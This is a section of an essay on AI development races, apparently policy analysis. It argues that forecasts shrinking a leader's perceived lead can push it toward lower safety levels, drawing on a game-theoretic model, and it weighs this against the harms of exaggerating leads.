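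### When doubting a lead speeds up the race

Much of the evidence on technology races gives reason to doubt that leads last, but spreading that doubt could do harm. In Armstrong and his co-authors' game with enmity at 0.5, a leader that thinks it is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a forecaster persuades it that the lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 percent. Under Anthropic's policy, too, a company that stops believing in its lead no longer has to adopt the stronger protections. American officials who read that China is only weeks behind may likewise decide that safety rules would put their lead at risk.

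This doesn't mean forecasters should exaggerate leads to keep everyone calm. A government that trusted an inflated estimate might pause for 12 months when a follower needs only four or five to catch up. It would probably also stop believing forecasters once it found out.

Doubt about a lead doesn't always have this effect, either. A leader that thinks it is only a month ahead believes the race is close, which in these models is the most dangerous thing it can believe. If it instead has no idea who will be ahead in three years, it has much less reason to cut corners, because it can't tell whether doing so would help. But people don't always respond to ignorance so calmly, as the fear of a German atomic bomb shows.

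A leader that is told its lead is short also needs to know whether speeding up would lengthen it. In the catch-up model, the extra lead from a temporary burst of speed starts to fade as soon as the burst ends. A forecaster who reports a short lead without mentioning this leaves out the best argument against racing to extend it.
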